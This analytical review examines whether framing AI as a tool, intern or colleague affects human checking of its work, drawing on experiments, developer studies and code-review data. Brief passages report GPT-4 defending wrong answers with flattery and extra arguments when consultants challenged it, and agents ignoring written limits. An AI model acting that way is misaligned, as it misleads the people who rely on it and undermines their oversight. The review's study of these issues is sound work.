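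Wiles and colleagues also report a formal test against the human employee and conclude that managers don't oversee AI employees the way they oversee people. This test adds less than it appears to, because it is the original regression with the human group as the baseline instead of the tool group. The estimated difference between the two kinds of company and its margin of error are therefore identical. The regression also assumes that the human label has the same effect in both kinds of company. Managers in the subgroup did relatively well with Alex, which raises the baseline there, so a direct comparison of ALEX-3 with the tool would probably show a drop somewhat smaller than 0.069.

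### Did managers pass the buck?

The rise in requests for another review is the experiment's strongest result statistically, and the researchers view it unfavourably. Matthew Kropp, one of them, told Rogelberg that people were "passing the buck" and making more work for someone else in the organisation. Wiles told HCAMag that the managers were thinking "it's already not my job". Boston University's business school, in a summary on Insights@Questrom, calls the extra escalation "unnecessary".

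Much of the additional review was necessary under the experiment's own scoring, which made requesting another review the better choice for anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors. Managers in the subgroup caught only about 30% of ALEX-3's errors on average. The share of managers in the subgroup whose choice matched their performance rose by about 17 percentage points with ALEX-3, from roughly half to two-thirds.

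The improvement doesn't show that managers had become better at judging their own work. When most people have caught fewer than half of the errors, almost anything that makes them ask for help more often will also make their requests look better justified. Still, a finance manager who has checked a budget memo poorly should want someone else to look at it, whatever her reason for asking.

The request could also do harm if a manager reads less carefully because she expects a colleague to catch what she misses. The colleague might then assume she has already checked the figures. But the experiment didn't have a second person review the documents, so it can't show whether escalation would have left more or fewer errors. It does support Kropp's point about cost, since every extra request takes somebody's time.

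### How reliable is the subgroup result?

The subgroup is small enough that a few dozen unusually careful or careless people could noticeably change its results. The draft doesn't give its size within the experiment, but 23% of 813 is about 187 managers, or roughly 62 for each introduction. The average scores in the tables are consistent with that share. The F1 results exclude another 100 people who didn't submit reviewed documents, which leaves about 164 managers in the subgroup, or 55 for each introduction.

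The important estimate is how much the effect of introducing ALEX-3 differs between companies with and without agents on their org charts. For the F1 score, this difference is 0.084, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. The draft's graphs show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and make the results look more certain.

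The responsibility results are weaker, because the two kinds of company differ only at the 10% significance level in how much responsibility participants assigned to themselves and to the AI. Wiles and colleagues also tested several outcomes, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. A common, rather strict correction for the four outcomes in the table would require a p-value below 0.0125. The result for requesting another review would meet that threshold, at about 0.004, but the result for the F1 score would not, at about 0.03.

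Whether the researchers planned to examine this subgroup matters for the same reason, since a team that divides its sample in many ways will often find an apparent effect in one of them. The public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists the three introductions and the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisational charts. A separate analysis plan may mention them, but it isn't public. The comparison wasn't arbitrary, because the researchers asked about charts in the survey before the experiment and had a sensible theoretical reason for making it. However, the planned sample of about 260 people per introduction was designed for the overall comparison and would be small for detecting effects in a quarter of the companies.

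The draft gives January 2025 as the date of the fieldwork, but this is almost certainly a slip, because the registration dates the experiment to 9–16 January 2026 and the university's ethics exemption is from December 2025. The managers were therefore reacting to the idea of an AI employee a year later than the draft implies, when more of them would have had some experience with agents.

Even if the subgroup effect is real, the organisational chart may not cause it. The researchers randomly assigned the introductions but couldn't randomly assign managers to companies. Companies with agents on their charts were larger on average (31% of their respondents worked at firms with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of other respondents), and their respondents were more junior (43% were at manager level rather than director or executive, compared with 30% elsewhere).

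Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size explained the pattern, and none did. They don't report a similar check for seniority, which could matter because a middle manager might feel less able than an executive to question an AI employee that her company assigned to her.

People who were used to the idea may also have taken in the introduction better, and a label can hardly affect those who missed it. Nearly all of the managers in the subgroup who read about ALEX-3 could later identify who had drafted the documents, compared with about nine in ten of those at other companies, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Roughly a quarter of the managers in the tool group couldn't identify the drafter.

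The researchers' explanation is that an AI employee seems real only where the company has treated one as real. Managers elsewhere may have read "ALEX-3" as just an odd phrase in the instructions. If so, the average result is weak evidence of what would happen after a company had worked with a named agent for a year. The experiment gives this explanation some support, but a better test would follow managers before and after their company added agents to its org chart, preferably with some departments doing so earlier than others.

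### How the press reported it

Many accounts gave the subgroup's result as though it applied to everyone. In *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, written for MIT Technology Review, O'Donnell (2026) said that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work was attributed to an AI employee. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Boston Consulting Group's (BCG) notice of a Harvard Business Review article by members of the research team, gave the same figure without mentioning the subgroup. Three of the four researchers work at BCG. The Star, HCAMag and Krass did explain that the introduction made little difference to most managers.

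The 18% probably refers to recall, the share of errors caught, while the 16% in the draft refers to the F1 score. Recall in the subgroup fell 7.1 points from 37%, a drop of about 19%, and a slightly different version of the data or analysis could easily give 18%. Across all managers, recall fell only 0.3 points from 41%, or less than 1%, so the 18% is badly misleading unless the subgroup is mentioned.

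The claims about job worries and trust seem to come from a different source. Rogelberg reports that managers in the AI employee group were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. But in the draft, the effect on job worries is not significant. About 21% of managers in the tool group were worried about their job security, and the share in the ALEX-3 group was less than one percentage point lower. Even in the subgroup, the estimated increase of about four points could be due to chance.

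In the draft's earlier survey, though, managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee were more likely to fear for their jobs and to say that their company's way of talking about AI reduced their trust. They answered those questions about a week before anyone read about ALEX-3, so the experiment can't have caused the answers. BCG's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), similarly links a 13% rise in uncertainty about professional identity to how leaders describe AI. Rogelberg's figures probably come from the same kind of survey comparison.

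A summary on the website of the researchers' own institute may have added to the confusion. In it, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list the erosion of professional identity and trust among the findings of "a randomized experiment", but the experimental results in the March draft don't support this. Leaders who talk about AI employees may make people anxious, but a company that plans to automate many jobs might also have anxious staff and be more likely to use the phrase.

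The experiment gives firmer support to the finding that the employee framing doesn't make people keener to adopt AI, but about 89% of managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, so there was little room for an increase. Reading about ALEX-3 did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee. In the tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable doing so, and the figure was 11 points higher among those who had read about ALEX-3. This offers some encouragement to executives who want staff to accept AI employees, though it comes from a single short exercise.

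### An earlier experiment on metaphors

Researchers had already shown that the metaphor used to describe an AI system can change people's opinion of it, even when the system stays the same. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues varied the metaphor that introduced a conversational agent. They chose metaphors that implied different levels of competence and warmth, which psychologists regard as the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. The 260 participants then worked with the agent, which was secretly a human operator who didn't know which metaphor each participant had seen.

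People who had read a metaphor implying low competence, such as a toddler, rated the agent higher after using it than people who had expected an expert, and were more willing to use it again and cooperate with it. This is probably because the agent exceeded their low expectations, while the same performance disappointed people who expected an expert. In a separate part of the research, people deciding whether to try a system preferred metaphors that implied high competence and warmth, so the description that attracts users may later disappoint them.

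This experiment predates ChatGPT and measured what people thought of the agent, whereas Wiles and colleagues measured how many errors they caught. People's opinion of an agent may not reflect how well they check its work. A finance manager who expects an intern's work may be delighted by a fluent budget memo, which could make her less inclined to compare the opening paragraph with the table.

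## Do people who call the model a junior check it like a junior's work?

People who call the model a junior don't consistently check its work like a junior's, judging by the little direct evidence available. When researchers interviewed software engineers and then watched them code, those who described the model as a junior engineer didn't consistently act on that description. These engineers had chosen the label themselves, so they presumably meant it, whereas in the ALEX-3 experiment the researchers chose the label and many managers may not have taken it seriously.

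### What the engineers said

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI. In the same session, they watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google; the other didn't have time. The participants had one to five years of experience.

According to the researchers, participants consistently described the AI as a junior colleague. The clearest example is a developer with five years of experience who treats it as a colleague "who is slightly a junior engineer" and trusts it, "but not 100%". He said he reads and understands the AI's code before running it. Another engineer recommended treating the AI as an assistant and its output as a reference. The researchers count this as the same framing, although an assistant needn't be inexperienced. Participants who described the AI this way were more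 likely to describe careful review and less likely to say they accepted suggestions wholesale.

Others admitted to checking less. One said that if the code runs and the tests pass, he usually just commits it to the project. Another said AI tools had made him lazy and that he overlooked things.

### What the engineers did

Each engineer chose one of three tasks, except for one who did all three. The tasks were to let website users update their profiles, to set up a new project, or to fix a bug that put uploaded files in the wrong user's folder. The task descriptions had no explicit security requirements, because the researchers wanted to see whether participants would raise security themselves.

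In the profile task, for example, they could miss a security flaw. The website receives a user's ID number along with the new name and biography. If the program uses that number without checking who is logged in, anyone can enter somebody else's number and change that person's profile.

None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, even though some had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. (One passage in the paper gives the figure as 12 of 14, probably by mistake, since the paper says elsewhere that none did.) Only two later caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw immediately that the AI's code took the ID number from the request, so any user could change any profile. The other fixed the upload bug and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. It mentioned denial-of-service attacks, which he hadn't considered.

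The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. They included the developer who called the AI "slightly a junior engineer", although he had chosen the profile task. By contrast, the man who asked about remaining concerns had said in his interview that he usually learns of a problem when someone files a ticket. Someone who had read only the interviews would probably have expected the first man to do better.

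Bappy and colleagues conclude that the junior comparison shapes how engineers describe their practice more reliably than it shapes the practice itself.

### What a study of 15 people can show

The study's few clear cases are enough to show that what engineers say and what they do can differ, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so the participants weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample, if two of 14 people caught the problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of engineers who would catch it would run from about 2% to 43%.

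The study also can't show whether the framing makes any difference. The paper doesn't report how many participants compared the AI to a junior, and its list of 20 interview codes doesn't include the comparison. Even a full count wouldn't help much, because only two engineers succeeded. If seven of the 14 participants had used the framing and it had no effect, the chance that both successful engineers came from the other seven would still be 7/14 × 6/13, or about 23%. With so few successes, we also can't conclude much from the finding that experience didn't predict who did well.

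The comparison is also difficult because nobody watched these engineers supervise a human junior. A senior engineer might also tell a junior only what the program should do, and plan to check for security problems later. So the engineers who left security out of their instructions may still have been treating the AI as a junior. The flaws they missed are stronger evidence that they weren't, because a supervisor who leaves security for the review has to look for it then. But these engineers might have missed similar flaws in a person's code.

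The participants may also be more careful at work than in the study. One said he was satisfied with the AI's code for the research but wouldn't be "in actual job life", and several said they review code more strictly when it is going to customers. The developer who described reading everything before running it may well do so in his job.

Other research is more favourable. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers often followed a "trust but verify" sequence, treating the AI's suggestions as drafts to modify as they went. In Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues' *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 57 people at one technology company, many said they kept only 25% to 50% of the code an assistant generated. These findings are compatible with the missed flaws, since an engineer can rewrite half of a draft to make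 it work without considering who should be allowed to use the feature.

Self-reports can also mislead even when they are accurate. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time, and participants described moving from writing code to supervising the AI. The study found that the balance between creating and verifying code had shifted, but that reviewing had not increased. A developer who writes much less code and reviews as much as before can truthfully say that she now mainly supervises, which may give the false impression that she checks more.

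### Consultants who handed over the whole task

A larger study, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), grouped 244 consultants by how they used GPT-4 on a business problem instead of by what they called the model. One of the researchers was Mollick, who popularised the intern comparison.

Walsh writes in *3 ways to use AI* that the participants were junior associates and consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They read interview notes and business data about a fictional company, recommended one of its three brands for investment, and wrote a memo to the company's chief executive. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was. They also recorded the consultants' exchanges with GPT-4 and interviewed them afterwards.

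From the way people worked, the researchers identified three groups. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Group | Share | How they worked | Quality of the memo | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Used the model at every stage, dividing up the task and challenging its answers | As persuasive as the centaurs' but less accurate | How to work with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the analysis themselves and asked for specific help | The most accurate | More about the business subject |
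| Self-automators | 27% | Gave the model the whole task, often in one or two exchanges | Less accurate than the centaurs' and the least persuasive | Neither |

One centaur, for example, asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators tended to paste all the data into a single prompt. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44% of them accepted the output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits. That 44% is about 29 people, or 12% of all the consultants.

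A consultant who left a memo unmodified may have read it twice and found nothing she wanted to change. Candelon and colleagues warn against using acceptance rates to measure engagement, because a cyborg who reworks an answer many times and then accepts it can look the same in the data as a self-automator. But self-automators had so few exchanges with the model that they can't have questioned it much in the conversation, and their memos were worse.

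The consultants all had the same task and the same model, and nobody told them how to work with it, so they came to work differently without the employer giving the model a label. But the researchers didn't assign people to the groups. Consultants who were already good at this kind of analysis may have preferred to do it themselves, which would explain at least part of the centaurs' greater accuracy.

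Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that self-automation is probably more common in ordinary offices, because these consultants were highly motivated and knew that researchers were studying them. She may be right, but the company was fictional, so a mistake would cost no client any money, which could have made the consultants less careful than usual.

The groups describe conduct, so they don't show whether the self-automators thought of GPT-4 as a tool, an intern or a colleague.

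### Relational dissonance

People may also describe a model one way and talk to it in another. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, use the term "relational dissonance" for a mismatch between how someone explicitly describes an AI system and the roles and tone that develop as they use it. They distinguish this from failing to carry out an intention. Someone who calls the model a tool and then praises it probably hasn't noticed any inconsistency.

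Gulay and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with 22 qualitative researchers, who interpret material such as interviews. Each participant used one of four AI systems to summarise fictional interview transcripts and propose two research questions. The team then compared the chat logs with what participants had said about AI in surveys and discussions.

One participant compared AI to a car they were driving and said they had to master "this tool". In the chat, the same person told the model "Excellent work!" and asked it to say when it didn't know something. Another described writing prompts as a skill like riding a bike, but then asked the model what would happen if they took a constructivist approach, which is more like consulting a colleague.

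Gulay and colleagues classified seven participants as "directors", who mainly gave orders, and seven as "trainers", who used feedback to shape the answers. The rest were partners, students or passive consumers of the model's output. These were the participants' dominant roles, and a person could switch between several within minutes. The trainers behaved much like people supervising an intern, even when they described the model as a tool.

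This evidence is open to other interpretations. "Excellent work!" may be simple politeness, or an attempt to get better answers. The researchers also found dissonance when a participant who had compared AI to a calculator gave it detailed orders, because they reasoned that a more predictable tool wouldn't need such control. If praise and strict orders both count as departures from the tool framing, it is hard to see how anyone could use a chatbot purely as a tool. Gulay and colleagues acknowledge that telling participants to work "in partnership with your AI" may have encouraged the behaviour they were studying.

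The workshops also didn't measure how well anyone checked the summaries. People can be friendly to the model and still review its work carefully. One participant exchanged compliments with ChatGPT while repeatedly correcting its analysis.

### Why might words and conduct differ?

Engineers know they are expected to say they check AI-written code carefully, and an interviewer who asks about security makes that fairly obvious. Junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) also said they were especially cautious because mistakes had worse consequences for them. Some may be, but interviews alone can't show whether someone is cautious or only wants to appear so.

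The wish to look careful can't fully explain the results of the coding sessions. Someone who mainly wanted to look careful could easily have done so a few minutes later, when she typed her first prompt while a researcher watched her screen. Some participants had also readily admitted to bad habits. Many of the others probably meant what they said about security but didn't think of it while trying to get a feature to work.

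Bappy and colleagues attribute much of this to how coding assistants work, with the user describing what the program should do and the assistant producing it. They cite an earlier experiment in which security prompts and warnings made developers less likely to use insecure AI-generated code. This fits the idea that people often have the knowledge but don't apply it until reminded, although the prompts and warnings may also have taught some developers something new.

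Time pressure is a better explanation for the missed flaws than for the missing instruction, since typing "users may edit only their own profile" takes only a few seconds. The sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes, including interviews that averaged 35, which left most people about 10 to 25 minutes to code. Developers also report similar problems at work, where 69% of those surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce.

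Fluent output could explain why people missed flaws afterwards, but it can't explain the missing instruction, because the model hadn't produced anything at that point. One engineer said her biggest concern was that code can look correct and still be insecure. Some of the cyborgs in the consultant study asked GPT-4 to check its own work, and its confident justification persuaded them that a wrong answer was right.

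Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a related study of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers to a similar problem. When they questioned a recommendation, the model first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its responses included apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. Further questioning led to a wider range of arguments. A consultant could therefore challenge the model several times, as a good supervisor would, and become more confident in a wrong answer.

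Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the model was from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, the model may sometimes have argued for a reasonable position. The engineer who asked about remaining security concerns also got a useful answer. His question may have worked better because he asked what was missing, whereas the consultants asked the model to justify an answer it had already given.

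Habit could explain both the missing instruction and the missed flaws. A developer who has gotten working code from hundreds of short requests has little reason to write a longer one or to read the result suspiciously. One engineer said he used to think more about unusual cases, and another said the AI should know more about security than he did. These remarks suggest habit or deference, but Bappy and colleagues didn't record how often the AI had worked well for each person.

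Older research on automation is only a rough guide to how people check a generative model's work. One finding is the "lumberjack effect", in which people who rely on more automation do worse when it fails. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that researchers established such effects with trained operators doing limited kinds of work. Most people who use generative models lack such training and use them for almost anything, so the effects could be weaker, stronger or different.

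Researchers could test whether habit affects checking by giving some people a long run of good drafts and others a mixture of good and bad ones, then giving everyone the same flawed draft and the same time to review it. If they also asked beforehand what each person compares the model to, they could see whether those who call it a junior find more of the errors.

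## How does review change when the model carries out long tasks by itself?

When an agent works for hours and returns a finished product, supervisors tend to put more effort into planning and delegate much of the checking. A supervisor can review an intern's draft in an afternoon, but an agent may change dozens of files while she is in meetings. METR's measurements suggest that agents can finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago.

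People who delegate this way often describe their own role instead of the model's. A software engineer reported "mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". A practitioner writing online told developers, "You are now an auditor." An author of data stories felt they had become a reviewer of the model's output.

Directors, auditors and managers review different amounts of other people's work. A film director watches every shot before it goes into the film. An auditor tests a sample of transactions and checks the company's controls, and a manager may see only a summary. If a developer says she directs a group of agents, we still don't know how much of their work she looks at.

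### From writing code to supervising it

The engineer who mentioned directing took part in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, which surveyed developers in October 2024 and April 2025. Ninety-five engineers completed both questionnaires. In the second, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. They described directing the assistant, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes, which the researchers call "supervisory engineering work". This work is broader than review because directing starts before there is any output to read.

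The ratings changed less than these descriptions suggest. Engineers rated six tasks on a five-point scale, from much less time to much more. The researchers compared creation (designing, writing and reorganising code) with verification (reviewing, testing and debugging). Verification had the higher average rating, and the gap grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points. This increase was statistically significant, but none of the changes in the individual tasks was. The researchers suggest that engineers who judge a suggestion while they are still writing may not think of that as "reviewing code".

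In both questionnaires, 84% said that AI had made them more productive. But among those who answered both, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or the feedback they got on their work rose from 14% to 27%. These self-reported results mostly concern assistants that offered suggestions as the engineer worked. An agent that returns a whole feature gives the engineer much more to evaluate at once.

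### Supervising a coding agent, stage by stage

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people supervise these newer agents. The researchers watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the agents. They adapted an older framework by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, made for people in charge of autopilots and industrial robots, into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, manual fixing and updating assets. They then used the adapted framework to analyse 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026.

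One participant's task included adding a delete feature. In a hypothetical version, a developer asks an agent to add a delete button to the website where her company stores its supplier contracts.

**Planning.** The supervisor sets the goal, the limits and the test of success. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands for the machine. A coding agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so the plan is also the instruction. Developers often revise it several times and ask a model to look for gaps. In the example, the developer writes that staff can delete contracts, that deleted contracts must be recoverable for 30 days and that the agent mustn't touch the login system. The job is done when a set of tests passes.

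**Monitoring and waiting.** While the agent works, the supervisor can read its reasoning, watch which files it changes and interrupt if something looks wrong, or she can leave it alone. Participants treated waiting as a separate stage. One used the time to plan the next job, and another watched YouTube. The developer checks after ten minutes, sees the agent preparing to edit the login system and repeats the limit. She then spends an hour on another project.

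To review the agent's work, participants read the changed code, ran tests and tried out the new feature. One explained that a plan can't capture everything he wants, so the agent fills some gaps by guessing, and he sees those guesses only when he reviews the work. In the example, all the tests pass and the button works, but when the developer logs in as a trainee, she can delete the legal department's contracts. Neither her plan nor the tests specified who could delete what.

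She would have missed this if she had only compared the result with her plan, because the plan had the same gap. The engineers that Bappy and colleagues observed left similar gaps in their first prompts.

**Teaching and manual fixing.** The supervisor can tell the agent what to correct or make the change herself. The developer tells the agent that only a contract's owner or an administrator may delete it, then has to review the result again. The button is also labelled "Delete permanently", but staff can recover deleted contracts. She changes the label herself because that is quicker than explaining the problem.

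**Updating assets** is an optional stage in which the developer turns a lesson into something later tasks can use, such as a test or a line in the agent's instruction file. For instance, the developer adds a rule that every new action must check the user's permissions. Because agents don't always follow written rules, some Reddit users preferred "hooks", small programs that run automatically at a fixed point, for example to test the code after every edit.

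By this stage, the developer is more like a contractor's client than an intern's supervisor. She writes a specification, goes away and inspects the finished job. As clients know, a contractor can meet the specification and still build the wrong thing.

### Where the effort goes

The developers on Reddit said they concentrated their effort on planning. They hoped a detailed plan would let the agent run longer with fewer corrections, and one claimed that agents could work "for days without interruption". Some had one model write the plan and another criticise it until the two agreed.

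The professionals handed over more of the review to agents than of any other stage. They set up agents to check other agents' work, sometimes using models from different companies because they expected each to miss different problems. One ran separate checks for security, missing tests and needless complexity because a single broad review had produced generic advice. Others still looked at the code themselves after the automated checks because they believed people and agents catch different mistakes.

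This doesn't measure how developers spend their time. In the first 30 discussions, Park and colleagues marked 1,114 relevant passages, including 366 about reviewing and 204 about planning. People therefore wrote more about reviewing, but that doesn't show where they spent their hours either. The researchers also picked the discussions with the most material on supervision, so the people in them probably think about it more than most developers do. Park and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether better planning leads to fewer errors.

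### More code than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company to show what can happen to review when agents greatly increase the amount of code. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into the shared code) per engineer within a year.

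| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, output per active developer reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025. AI may not account for all of the increase, since the study's main estimate of its effect is 1.46 times. The total number of pull requests grew more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average.

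People at the company still did more reviewing overall. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number reviewed by a person rose from 89 to roughly 211, while the number no person reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

Despite this, He and colleagues found that merge rates stayed roughly flat, with the slight decline shown in the table. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change also fell slightly. If the company had suddenly begun accepting a lot of code that broke its product, we would expect more reverts. They also found that in the week or two after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature. These figures are reasonable evidence against a sharp drop in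 quality.

Merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that review still works. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would produce a high merge rate. Reverts include only the problems that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. The flaw in the contracts website could go unnoticed for months, until a trainee deleted the wrong contract, and the company might then fix it with a new pull request instead of a revert.

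Bug fixes per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times the earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. Reverts per developer also grew, to 1.4 times the earlier level, even though the share of reverts fell.

The rates may have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught as much as people used to, because human review never prevented many reverts, or because some of the damage had not appeared yet. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may have had different results.

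### Who counts as a reviewer?

Developers on public software projects also sometimes merge code that no one else has looked at. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people produced with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But in Agarwal, Miller and colleagues' *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones (about 14%) by early 2026.

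Part of the difference may come from how researchers classify the developer who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues got opposite answers to whether agent-written code receives more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether they counted the developer as an independent reviewer or as an author checking her own work.

If the agent is a tool, the developer using it is the author of the code and somebody else should review it, but if the agent is a colleague, she can count as the reviewer. Her position is somewhere between author and reviewer, since she didn't write the code but does want her project finished. A company that requires "human review" should probably specify whether her own reading is enough.

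### A theory of why reviewers read less

These contradictory results led Agarwal and colleagues to look for explanations in what practitioners write. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads and drew a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled relevant passages, and the researchers then worked largely by hand to build the labels into a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

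Much of the theory depends on review depth, meaning how much attention a reviewer gives to a change. Agents produce more code, so each reviewer has more to read and starts to skim. The code also looks polished, which makes her less suspicious. Since no person wrote it, she may have nobody to ask why it works as it does, so she has to work out the intention herself.

Shallow review can make later review worse. A team that approves code without understanding it builds up what practitioners call "comprehension debt", which makes the next change to that code harder to judge. Reviewers who spend less time programming may also lose some of the skill they need to find mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues argue that teams can influence these effects through their review policies and their reviewers' expertise, so AI need not make review worse.

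Sceptical practitioners check the work more closely, and some of them do compare the model to a junior. One treats AI-written code like the work of "a junior dev who's super confident, but only moderately competent" and claims to read every line. Another describes an unreliable junior whose work needs "100% scrutiny, every time, forever", which suggests a junior who doesn't learn.

Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims to test. Their sources include companies that sell review tools, and some of the posts may be AI-written. In the records of He and colleagues, human comments became rarer as the load doubled, which is consistent with the claim that a heavier load makes review shallower. But automated reviewers may have made some of the comments that people would otherwise have written, so people could have read just as carefully and found less to add.

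### What people keep for themselves

People who give a model most of the work often keep for themselves the decisions that determine what the result means. *Harnessing LLMs Without Surrendering Control* (2026) interviewed 12 experts in data storytelling, which combines charts and text to explain something to the public. The experts readily delegated programming, debugging and data processing, but wanted to keep control of the storyline, the claims and the overall design.

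One professional said that a model had written all the code for a project, but only after the team had chosen the charts. Another, an author, prepared an outline and a design specification before opening the chat. This author thought that a person had to decide the order of the parts and how one event caused another, which took "a kind of director's thinking". The author used "director" for work they refuse to delegate, whereas the engineer quoted earlier used "directing" to mean getting the model to do the work.

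The authors who kept these decisions still had to check the model's work. One tested whether each source the model supplied was real and supported the conclusion. Another kept revising because the model changed the tone. The author who had become a reviewer of the model's output missed some of the joy of the work and some of the practice in thinking.

Some of the developers on Reddit did part of the work themselves for a different reason. One still made the difficult decisions about a system's architecture, because doing so required understanding what the agent was building. Another periodically rewrote "one risky function" without the agent to stay familiar with the code. This takes time in the short run, but it may make the developer better at reviewing the rest of the code.

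The storytellers' boundary may be less common elsewhere. The storytellers had published research or won recognition for their stories, so they had strong reasons to value originality and emphasise their own contribution. The interviews lasted 20 to 35 minutes, and the researchers didn't observe them at work. The finance manager could still use the idea by reading the cost table and deciding about the contract before the model drafts the memo. She would then already know that a sentence claiming the contract saves money was wrong.

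### When Claude "leads"

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own research and development it delegates in this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the company's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August 2026. Under the definition it quotes, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Anthropic says its own models made the ratings, so the figure depends on how well a model can judge who did what.

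Under the definition, a person still makes the request and approves the result, even though "leads" suggests that Claude chooses the direction of the research. OpenAI's "research intern" has a broadly similar arrangement. The two companies therefore use titles from opposite ends of the hierarchy for much the same division of labour, so readers need the definition as well as the title to tell who does what.

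Bodkin and colleagues object that the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand what she approves, so her authority may be only formal. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". We can't tell from two remarks how common this is, but both people work at companies that build these models, and we might expect staff there to be better than most at supervising them.

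## Should workplaces speak of a tool or a colleague, and what else protects review?

A workplace can follow most of the good advice from advocates of colleague language without calling the model a colleague. Tool language has a somewhat better case when someone has to approve the output, mainly because it keeps the work in that person's name. But many of the arguments on both sides come from opinion pieces, and the available experiments suggest that changing the wording does little by itself, at least in the short run. Named owners, review standards and narrower permissions may do more, although the people who recommend them mostly haven't tested them.

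### The case for colleague language

Many people type one line into a chatbot, get a mediocre answer and blame the software. An article in the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer compares this to using a vending machine and argues for treating the model as a new hire. A manager would tell a new employee what the work is for, who will read it and what a good result looks like. She would also criticise the first draft instead of accepting it.

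Joseph Fuller of Harvard makes a similar case for whole organisations. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues that treating agents like employees gives each one a defined role, clear limits and regular evaluation, which helps leaders decide what work should go to people and what should go to agents. He also expects staff to accept agents more readily when companies present them as solutions to everyday frustrations. He would keep humans responsible for oversight and risk, so his version doesn't involve blaming the agent.

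These arguments aren't backed by measurements, and some of their details are doubtful. Chief Learning Officer claims that "every correction builds capability", but the coding agents that Guo and colleagues tested repeated a corrected mistake about as often as agents that had never seen it. Going back and forth with the model doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, as the consultants who challenged GPT-4 throughout their task wrote less accurate memos than those who did the analysis themselves. In the organisational-chart experiment, the employee label didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI.

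The advice about briefing is still sound, but a company could give it without mentioning a new hire, for example on a template headed "Instructions for the drafting tool". The best remaining reason to mention a new hire is that people already know how to brief one. A busy manager may remember "explain it as you would to a new employee" more easily than a list of eight things to include.

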